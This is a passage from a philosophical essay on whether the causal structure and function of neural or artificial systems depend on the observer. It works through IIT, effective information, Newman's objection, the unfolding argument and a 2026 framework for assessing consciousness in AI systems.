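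4. Repeat this for every possible division and keep the result for the weakest point, where a cut makes the least difference relative to the most it could have made.

Among overlapping sets, only the one with the highest score counts as a system. In one example, a unit scores 0.04 alone, 0.17 with a neighbour, and 0.13 when a third unit is added, so the boundary goes around the first two units.

The same rule selects the grain, meaning the size of the units and the length of the time steps. Researchers could describe a brain in terms of regions, neurons or molecules, and in steps of minutes or milliseconds. According to the theory, the correct grain is the one that gives the system the highest $\varphi_s$, provided that each larger unit is also more integrated than any system made from its own parts.

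Anyone who follows the rule correctly gets the same boundary and grain, whatever their interests. Albantakis and colleagues justify the rule by appealing to a principle that "what exists is what exists the most", and to the fact that an experience has definite borders. Those may be good reasons in a theory of consciousness, but they give a physiologist no reason to think that the set of three units, with its score of 0.13, is less real than the pair. Albantakis and colleagues also describe a network of six units that scores 0.15 and is excluded because four of those units together score 0.27. They agree that, from outside, all six undoubtedly behave as an integrated whole.

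The numbers also depend on how the theory measures a difference. The 2014 version used a distance between probability distributions, which the 2023 version replaced. Albantakis and colleagues say that some choices remain open, such as how to treat background conditions and how to resolve ties. The rule as a whole predicts which part of the brain supports consciousness, so evidence can count for or against it. But the full calculation is not feasible for more than about a dozen units, so nobody has used it to find the boundary or grain of a real brain.

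### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who developed his approach with Albantakis and Tononi, selects the grain with a simpler measure. Effective information is the answer to a practical question: if someone sets a system to one of its states at random, how much does that choice tell us about what the system does next? For a system with $n$ states, it is

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} T(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{T(y\mid x)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'}T(y\mid x')}$$

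$T(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the system moves to state $y$ after something sets it to state $x$. The denominator is the probability of $y$ when all the states are set equally often. Terms with zero probability add nothing. The measure is high when each state reliably leads to one successor and different states have different successors.

Each of the eight states of the three-unit loop has one successor, and no two states share one. Every successor therefore has an average probability of 1/8, and the effective information is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. But the active loop never becomes silent. If an observer leaves out the silent state and sets only the seven active ones, the result is $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81 bits. The loop's wiring and response rules are the same in both calculations, and only the range of interventions differs.

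Hoel proposes choosing the grain with the most effective information, which is not always the finest. Suppose a system has four states. From $a$, $b$ or $c$, it moves to one of those three at random, and from $d$ it always stays at $d$. At this grain, the effective information is about 0.81 bits. Merging $a$, $b$ and $c$ leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information to 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information because it ignores differences that have no reliable consequences. In the loop, by contrast, merging the seven active states into one would reduce the effective information from 3 bits to 1.

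However, the result for the four-state system depends on an assumption about how often to set each state. The coarse calculation sets $d$ half the time and the merged state half the time, which amounts to setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ a sixth of the time each. If we use those frequencies in the fine description, its effective information is also 1 bit. The coarse description scored higher only because the calculation weighted all states equally within each description, and the two descriptions have different states.

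Equal weighting is a reasonable convention that stops researchers from choosing frequencies to suit themselves, but no experiment on the four-state system could show that it is the right one. Even Ma and Kanai, who want a system's own responses to determine its grain, acknowledge that different criteria can yield different grains for the same system.

### Newman's objection

All these proposals assume that a description of structure has some definite content. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals the structure of the physical world but little else about it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that if we know only the abstract structure of something, we know hardly anything except how many elements it has.

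His argument uses the mathematical meaning of "relation", which is any set of ordered pairs. The loop has links from C to A, from A to B, from A to C, and from B to C. If a cup stands for A, a spoon for B and a plate for C, the pairs (plate, cup), (cup, spoon), (cup, plate) and (spoon, plate) form a relation with exactly the same pattern as the loop's wiring. Any three objects will do, so we don't need to examine them to know that such a relation holds. So if we claim that some relation among these things has this pattern, we claim only that there are enough of them. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

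The usual reply is to say that "A drives B" means that changing A's activation would change B's. Moving the cup doesn't move the spoon, so the crockery lacks the loop's causal structure, even though we can list the same pattern of pairs for it. This reply seems right, but structure in this sense is no longer purely abstract. A table of transitions describes a network only if its entries specify what would happen if something set those particular units, and we can't get that interpretation from the table alone.

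In *Are observers reducible to structures?*, the physicist Stoica (2023) raises a related difficulty. He argues that physical laws express relations and that we can rewrite them in many sets of variables without favouring any one set, much as we could describe the shift counter using either A, B, C or P, Q, R. The same state of the world then contains different patterns depending on which variables we use.

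Stoica imagines a woman who remembers a table in the corner of her kitchen. He shows that the world can be described in other variables that keep the pattern making up the woman and her memories the same, while the rest of the world can look like anything, with or without a table. If every such pattern were an observer, he argues, memories would be no more accurate than random guesses. Since our memories are much more accurate than that, he concludes that there must be more to an observer than structure.

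Stoica's argument is strongest against the view that an observer is a pattern at one moment. The change of variables in this step keeps the woman's present state the same, but it may change the form of the laws, and therefore how she and her surroundings would respond to interference. Those responses are part of causal structure. Still, Stoica denies that experiments can single out our usual variables, because the alternatives are functions of them and just as real. If he is right, our ability to set A more easily than P may depend on what kind of physical things we are, as well as on the counter.

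### A crab's stomach

The stomatogastric ganglion of a crab is a good place to test whether tracing the connections between cells in a real nervous system gives a description of structure that is independent of the observer. It has only about 30 nerve cells, which control the muscles of the stomach, and physiologists worked out most of its connections decades ago. The ganglion produces a fast rhythm that moves food through a filter and a slower one that works a set of teeth inside the stomach.

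Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how strongly one nerve cell affects another and how readily a cell fires. Eve Marder and other physiologists found that different neuromodulators make this ganglion produce different patterns, and that some cells can leave one rhythm and join the other. An anatomist would draw the same cells and synapses before and after such a switch. So the diagram of connections omits part of the causal structure, namely how strongly the cells affect one another and how they respond.

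The loop of two units that excited each other with weights of 2 shows how large the difference can be. Let a neuromodulator multiply both weights by $m$. The activity can then settle only where

$$x = 2m\tanh(x)$$

If $m$ is 1, the loop can hold its activity at about 1.9, as before. If $m$ is 0.4, the only solution is zero, and any activity dies away. The same connections can therefore store a value when $m$ is 1 but not when it is 0.4.

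Whether the neuromodulator has changed the loop's structure or only its state depends on how the observer treats $m$. An observer who treats $m$ as a fixed background condition will say that the loop has two structures at different times. Another who includes $m$ among the variables can say that the loop has one structure throughout, and that the amount of the chemical is part of its state. The two observers agree about the results of every experiment. The first description will probably be more convenient for an experimenter who studies the loop for a few seconds, while $m$ hardly changes, but the second will be more useful over a day.

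Something similar happens in the human brain during deep sleep and some forms of anaesthesia. Oizumi and colleagues note that the anatomical connections stay the same, while the effects of cortical regions on one another become almost uniform.

A complete record of activations can miss a change in a network's causal structure. Albantakis and colleagues compare a five-unit network in which one unit happens to be off with the same network when that unit is permanently fixed in the off state. The activations are identical at that moment. On their account, however, the possibility that the unit could have been on is part of the network's causal structure. Fixing the unit removes that possibility, so the system shrinks to the other four units and the number of distinctions falls from 23 to 14.

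### Three kinds of independence

Causal structure does not depend on labels. Ma and Kanai compare it to a triangle on a graph, whose angles stay the same if someone swaps the names of the axes.

The description of structure also doesn't depend on the choice of inputs and outputs, because the response rules already cover every clamp that an observer might consider. Structure differs from function in this way, since nobody could call C a change detector or a predictor without choosing inputs and outputs.

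Causal structure depends on some theoretical choices. An observer has to decide which variables are the units, where the system ends, how finely to distinguish its states, which interventions to include, and what to treat as background. IIT and effective information replace some of these decisions with calculations, but the calculations rest on principles and conventions that theorists have to choose.

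Some of these choices are mistakes that experiments can expose. If a researcher leaves A out of her model of C, she will find that the same activation in B is sometimes followed by activity in C and sometimes not. She can call the difference noise, but someone who includes A will predict C perfectly. Other choices lead to different descriptions that are all correct, such as the two accounts of the neuromodulator. Two observers can then draw different diagrams of one network and still agree on how it would respond to any intervention.

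## What follows for the claim that consciousness is a matter of function?

Functionalism defines mental states by their roles in a system. If those roles depend on who describes the system, there seems to be a simple objection to it:

1. Whether a system is conscious does not depend on who describes it.
2. Which function a part of the system has does depend on who describes it.
3. So being conscious cannot consist in having parts with such functions.

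Step 1 is hard to give up, because a neuroscientist can't stop your toothache from hurting by choosing different inputs and outputs for your brain. Searle and Lerchner accept the whole argument. Supporters of IIT also deny that consciousness consists in functions, and identify it with causal structure instead. Most functionalists reject step 2, and Dennett, discussed below, also weakens step 1.

Another possible reply is that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a unit's function can depend on the interface without depending on who describes it. Unit C is an XOR gate relative to one interface and a change detector relative to another. Anyone can check both facts, and the describer only chooses which to mention. Similarly, a town's distance depends on where one measures from, but its distance from London is the same whoever measures it. A functionalist can therefore say that a system is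 conscious if it carries out a certain function relative to a certain interface. As long as the theory specifies the interface, whether the system is conscious doesn't depend on who describes it.

However, the theory then needs a reason for specifying that interface rather than another. Suppose a crude theory says that a system is conscious if one of its parts predicts another. C predicts A when the loop runs freely, but not when a random signal clamps A. If success at any interface is enough, a great many simple systems will be conscious. If only one interface counts, the theory has to explain why.

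Someone who takes a part's function to be the effect it was selected for can reject step 2, because a part's history does not depend on who describes it. But if consciousness is a matter of function in this sense, an exact copy of the hunting animal, formed by chance, would feel nothing until selection had acted on it.

### Defining every state at once

The philosopher David Lewis worked out a form of functionalism that assigns functions to all the parts together. We write down everything a psychological theory says about how mental states relate to stimuli, to behaviour and to each other. For example, injury causes pain, pain causes a wish for it to stop, and the two together cause wincing unless the person is determined to hide the pain. We then replace the mental words with variables, which gives a statement of the form "there are states $x$, $y$ and $z$ such that injury causes $x$, $x$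 causes $y$, and so on". To be in pain is to be in whatever state takes the place of $x$. Nobody has to label a state as pain beforehand or choose which of its relations to count. Only the stimuli and the behaviour keep their ordinary descriptions, and both are at the body's surface.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, emphasise that the relations among internal states separate functionalism from behaviourism, which defines a mental state by dispositions to behave. Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. A behaviourist seems forced to say they feel no pain, whereas a functionalist can say they are in pain because they are in a state that injury causes and that they want to end.

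The three-unit loop shows what the fixed surface contributes. Suppose a theory says that there are three quantities, each 0 or 1, that obey the loop's rule:

$$x(t+1)=z(t) \qquad y(t+1)=x(t) \qquad z(t+1)=x(t)\ \mathrm{XOR}\ y(t)$$

A, B and C fit this description. So do C, A and "A XOR B", in that order, if we allow any quantity we can calculate from the loop's state. The next value of C is A XOR B, the next value of A is C, and the next value of A XOR B is C XOR A. In the active loop, seven sets of three quantities fit, not counting the set in which all three are always 0. The relations alone therefore don't determine which quantity is $x$. If we add that $x$ is the activation that drives a certain muscle, and a wire runs from A to that muscle, only the original set remains.

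So defining all the states at once is a good reply to step 2 if the surface is in a definite place. In humans and other animals, anatomy largely determines where the surface is. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block pointed out that deciding how a theory should describe the inputs and outputs there is harder. If it describes the outputs as movements of arms and legs, nothing without limbs can have a mind like ours, but if it describes them only as abstract signals, too much may qualify. As an example of the second problem, Block imagined a rich man manipulating the economy of a small country until its credits and debits had the functional organisation of a person.

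### Defining a workspace without an interpreter

Scientific theories of consciousness rarely define their terms as strictly as Lewis wanted. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when many specialised processes in the brain can use it at once. Neuroscientists have a fair idea of what this means in a human brain, but Kanai and Fujisawa ask how anyone could tell whether a different kind of system has a global workspace.

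They think that a theory of consciousness should eventually apply to any system whose dynamics we can describe fully, whether it is a brain, a hurricane or a computer. The description might be a table of transition probabilities, at least as detailed as the theory requires. Applying the theory to that table should determine whether the system is conscious, and which part of it is, without a judgement call. The theory therefore needs mathematical definitions of "workspace", "broadcasting" and "ignition" (the sudden spread of activity through the workspace).

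Such definitions can be exact and still be wrong. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. Kanai and Fujisawa consider what would happen if any transformation $y=f(x)$ counted as a representation of the representation $x$. Every layer of a feedforward network would then represent the layer before it, and consciousness would be nearly everywhere. If an estimate of uncertainty counted instead, most image classifiers would be conscious, because a routine final step turns their scores into probabilities. Both definitions are implausible even though they don't depend on an interpreter, and Kanai and Fujisawa don't offer a better one.

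Their reply to the argument thus depends partly on theories that have yet to be developed. They concede that current functionalist theories rely heavily on human interpretation, but they see no reason why later versions should. At present, each observer chooses the interface and can decide case by case what counts as a workspace. They would require the theory to specify this once for all systems. The theory could then turn out to be wrong, for instance by placing consciousness in the wrong part of the human brain.

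Ma and Kanai concede less, accepting the argument where a function is only a label but not where it consists of states and transitions whose description experiments could show to be wrong.

### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a different defence in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*. He held that we attribute beliefs by taking the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. This seems to make beliefs depend on the person taking the stance. Dennett replied that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has noticed the pattern.

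For example, a complete record of unit C's activations over 700 steps takes 700 binary digits, but "0111001, a hundred times" is a much shorter description of the same record. If noise has changed seven of the digits, we can keep the short description and add a list of exceptions. Ten binary digits are enough to give the position of each exception, so the list takes only 70. If we instead describe C as repeating every five steps, we need about 300 exceptions, and the list alone is longer than the original record. So an observer has to look for a pattern in the record and can't simply invent one.

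Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data. One might prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions, and the other a complicated pattern with few. He thought both patterns could be real, and that there might be no deeper fact about which one described a person's true beliefs.

That may be acceptable for beliefs, which are often vague anyway, but it is harder to accept for pain. If one good description of an animal included pain and another equally good one did not, step 1 would still seem to require an answer about whether the animal was suffering. Dennett was willing to give up some of this definiteness. In *Consciousness Explained*, also from 1991, he argued that there need be no exact fact about when something becomes conscious. His reply will therefore not satisfy anyone who thinks a pain is either there or not.

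### Replacing a loop with a chain

Someone who gives up on functions can look to causal structure, which doesn't require a choice of inputs and outputs. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue that this leads to a different problem, and they criticise both IIT and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory. Lamme holds that the first sweep of signals through the visual cortex is unconscious, and that we become conscious of what we see when higher areas send signals back to lower ones.

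A very small example shows how the argument works. Suppose a device has to report whether a light has flashed since the start of a trial. The input $u$ is 1 during a flash and 0 otherwise. One unit, M, can do this if it is connected to itself:

$$M(t+1) = M(t)\ \mathrm{OR}\ u(t)$$

Once M is active, it keeps itself active. A second device has no loops. Unit $D_1$ copies the input, $D_2$ copies $D_1$, and an output unit, $O$, combines them:

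$$D_1(t+1)=u(t) \qquad D_2(t+1)=D_1(t) \qquad O(t+1)=u(t)\ \mathrm{OR}\ D_1(t)\ \mathrm{OR}\ D_2(t)$$

All the units start silent. If the light flashes only at the first step, the two devices respond like this:

| After step | M (loop) | O (chain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

For trials of up to three steps, the devices give the same answers as each other, whatever the light does. At the fourth step, the chain no longer stores the first flash. Storing it for longer takes one more delay unit for each extra step.

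Doerig and colleagues call this replacement "unfolding". They state the equivalence without a time limit, citing theorems that feedforward and recurrent networks can each approximate any input-output function. But the theorem for feedforward networks covers inputs of a fixed size, so it applies only to streams of inputs with a limited length. This does little harm to the argument, since experiments and lives are also limited in length. Size is a more practical obstacle, because a feedforward network usually needs many more neurons. Doerig and colleagues agree, and they think brains have loops because brains have to fit inside a skull.

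They then imagine that surgeons replace the part of a woman's brain that processes sound. The original part has recurrent loops. The implant is feedforward, but it converts the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing ones. The rest of her brain receives the same spikes it would have received from the original part, so she says the same things about the sound of rain. If supporters of a theory that requires loops for consciousness say that she still hears the rain consciously, they concede that the loops were unnecessary. If they say that she doesn't, nothing she says or does could support their claim.

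Four premises lie behind this dilemma:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, a feedforward system with the same input-output function exists, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't assume from the start that some internal measurement indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out which internal workings matter.

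Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science. They also make the reverse argument, that an engineer can raise a feedforward network's $\Phi$ to any level without changing its outputs. The engineer inserts a recurrent network with an enormous $\Phi$, then adds a feedforward stage that undoes its effect on the signal. In the same way, a device could report seeing a cat while IIT implied that it was smelling ham.

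They leave open the possibility that $\Phi$ is useful. Human brains may well have a higher $\Phi$ when awake, because integrating information is an efficient way to do what an awake brain does. A measure based on $\Phi$ could then indicate whether a patient is conscious without explaining what consciousness is.

According to Doerig and colleagues, functionalist theories escape the dilemma because unfolding preserves functions. A feedforward workspace could be a chain of layers in which each layer copies its contents to the next and many other processes read from whichever layer they need, so the information would still be widely available. If supporters of workspace theory insisted that a workspace must contain loops, their theory would face the same dilemma as Lamme's.

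### What counts as the same function?

Whether M and the chain have the same function depends on the choice of interface. Their functions are the same if the light is the only input, the report is the only output, and a trial lasts at most three steps, but differ if a trial lasts four steps.

The functions also differ if an experimenter may interfere with the output units. Suppose the light flashes at step 1, and after step 2 she holds the output unit at 0 for a moment. M then loses its only record of the flash, which was its own activation. In the chain, $D_2$ still holds a record, so $O$ becomes active again at the next step. This difference doesn't depend on labels, but it need not refute the unfolding argument, because Doerig and colleagues count direct interference with a brain, for example through electrodes, as another input. An engineer could build a second chain in which the signal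 that silences $O$ also silences $D_1$ and $D_2$, and that chain would match M in this test too. But the first chain would no longer count as equivalent to M, so whether two networks have the same function still depends on which interventions the comparison includes.

Usher and colleagues argue that restricting the evidence to inputs and outputs would rule out functionalism too. They distinguish a system's behaviour, the algorithm that produces the behaviour, and the physical structure that runs the algorithm. Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, just as different structures can. For instance, a program could begin by adding 5 to a number and subtracting it again without changing its answers. Another example is Blockhead, a machine that Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up sensible replies in a gigantic table. If we can't use people's reports to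 distinguish a loop from a chain, we can't use them to distinguish a global workspace from such a table either, and global workspace theory is then as untestable as Lamme's.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answered an earlier version of this objection in 2022, arguing that if we define the workspace by its function, the table has one too. Usher and colleagues reply that the workspace and the table are different algorithms that share only their behaviour, and that someone who thinks shared behaviour is enough for consciousness is closer to behaviourism than to functionalism. This reply seems right, because if behaving like us were enough to have a workspace, the theory's claims about sharing information among processes would add nothing.

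Usher and colleagues also deny that internal measurements must be circular. They propose using magnetic pulses to disrupt recurrent processing in one area of the brain. The researchers could try this on themselves and notice whether their experience changed, or ask volunteers whether theirs did. They could interpret the result without assuming that recurrent processing is necessary for consciousness.

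The experiment would be worth doing, but it might not separate structure from function. A pulse that disrupts the loops in an area also changes the signals the area sends to the rest of the brain. If the volunteers stopped seeing part of a picture, either change could be responsible. The hearing implant would separate the two, since it removes the loops and keeps the signals, but the patient's reports would stay the same by design.

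Usher and colleagues partly anticipate this. They answer that a pulse experiment can still test whether loops are necessary in human beings, and suggest that scientists might say nothing for now about systems very different from us. They would also give less weight to the reports of a feedforward robot. We trust what people say about their experiences when they have no reason to lie, the connection between their experience and speech is intact, and they are like us in relevant ways. A feedforward robot would differ from us in a way that may be relevant. The cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain whose processing Usher and colleagues compare to a feedforward network's, seems to have no particular role in consciousness. This is only weak evidence that feedforward processing isn't enough for consciousness, because the cerebellum also does different work from the cortex.

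Their paper also argues that Lamme's theory would be a form of functionalism, rather than an alternative to it, if we count having loops as part of a system's functional organisation. Functionalists hold that the material of a system doesn't matter, so neurons and silicon could support the same mind, but the pattern of connections could still matter.

### Preserving the algorithm or the causal structure

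A framework from September 2026 turns this point into a way of sorting theories. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, designed it to help assess whether AI systems are conscious. They describe a system at five levels, from coarse to fine:

1. its behaviour
2. the algorithm by which it processes information
3. the causal structure of its physical parts
4. the functions of a living organism, such as keeping itself alive
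5. the organism's interaction with its environment

Two systems that are alike at a finer level of description are also alike at coarser levels, but the reverse need not be true. A theory's "critical level" is the coarsest description that keeps everything relevant to consciousness according to that theory. We can find it by asking what a replacement brain would have to preserve. If consciousness depends on the algorithm, engineers could change the hardware in any way that left the algorithm intact. Under IIT, they would also have to preserve the physical causal structure.

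Chandaria and colleagues use these levels to examine Searle's remark that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet. A storm needs water, which the simulation lacks, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add, because adding only requires the right steps. Searle's comparison therefore works if consciousness is like a storm in this respect, but it gives no reason to think so.

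One of their examples, taken from Findlay and colleagues (2024), shows that two systems can be equivalent at the level of behaviour and still differ greatly under IIT. A recurrent network of four binary units and a computer built from 117 units produce the same stream of outputs, but the network's $\Phi$ is 391.25 and the computer's is below 6.

The framework doesn't give every theory a single place. Chandaria and colleagues interpret recurrent processing theory in two ways:

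| | Computational reading | Causal-structure reading |
|---|---|---|
| What a replacement must preserve | The algorithm | Physical parts that affect each other in both directions |
| A deep feedforward network that mimics the loops | Equivalent to the original | Not equivalent, since signals go only one way |

Lamme's experiments fit both readings equally well, because the algorithm and the physical loops normally occur together in a human brain. Global workspace theory is similarly ambiguous. Ignition could be a step in an algorithm that makes information widely available, or a physical event in which groups of neurons begin to sustain each other's activity.

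In their survey of theories of consciousness, Chandaria and colleagues classify recurrent processing theory as computational and say that, on this theory, purely feedforward networks are not conscious, however intelligent they are. These two claims conflict if a deep enough feedforward network can run the same algorithm as a recurrent one, because a purely computational theory should then treat the two networks alike.

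It isn't clear when two systems run the same algorithm. By a loose standard, M and the chain do, because both work out whether there has been a flash. A stricter standard would distinguish them, because the chain also records when the flash occurred. After two steps, $D_2$ is active if the flash came at the first step and $D_1$ is active if it came at the second, while M is in the same state in both cases. Chandaria and colleagues apply a strict standard when they say that the four-unit network and the 117-unit computer have different algorithms despite their identical outputs. They seem to apply a looser one when they say that a feedforward network can be algorithmically equivalent to a recurrent one. An observer can't choose just any standard, but anyone who claims that consciousness depends on the algorithm has to say which standard they mean.

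This disagreement strongly affects the framework's results, because the framework combines the evidence at each level with the probability that the level is the critical one. In illustrative calculations for current language models, the probability that a model has the capacity for consciousness ranged from less than 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how Chandaria and colleagues interpreted the evidence and which levels they favoured. They warn that these figures show how sensitive the answer is to its assumptions and are not an established range.

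### Functions as evidence

The argument from observer-relativity is about what consciousness consists in. Even if it succeeds, functions can be good evidence that someone is conscious. A doctor can treat a patient's squeezing a hand on request as evidence of consciousness without believing that consciousness is the ability to do so. Kanai and Fujisawa likewise accept that a theory tied to human brains can be useful for predicting whether a patient under anaesthesia feels pain.

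The evidence can also come from an interface inside the body. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state, awake but unaware, after a car accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house. A scanner showed that her brain activity during each task was much like that of healthy volunteers. She did not respond at the interface a doctor normally uses, where speech is the input and movement is the output, but she seemed to follow instructions when brain activity was treated as the output.

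Once the researchers had chosen that interface, how she responded to the instructions was a matter of fact, whichever theory of consciousness is right. Critics questioned what her response showed, suggesting that the word "tennis" might have produced the activity automatically. This disagreement is about what her brain would do with other inputs, so an experimenter can test it by playing her sentences that mention tennis without asking her to imagine anything.
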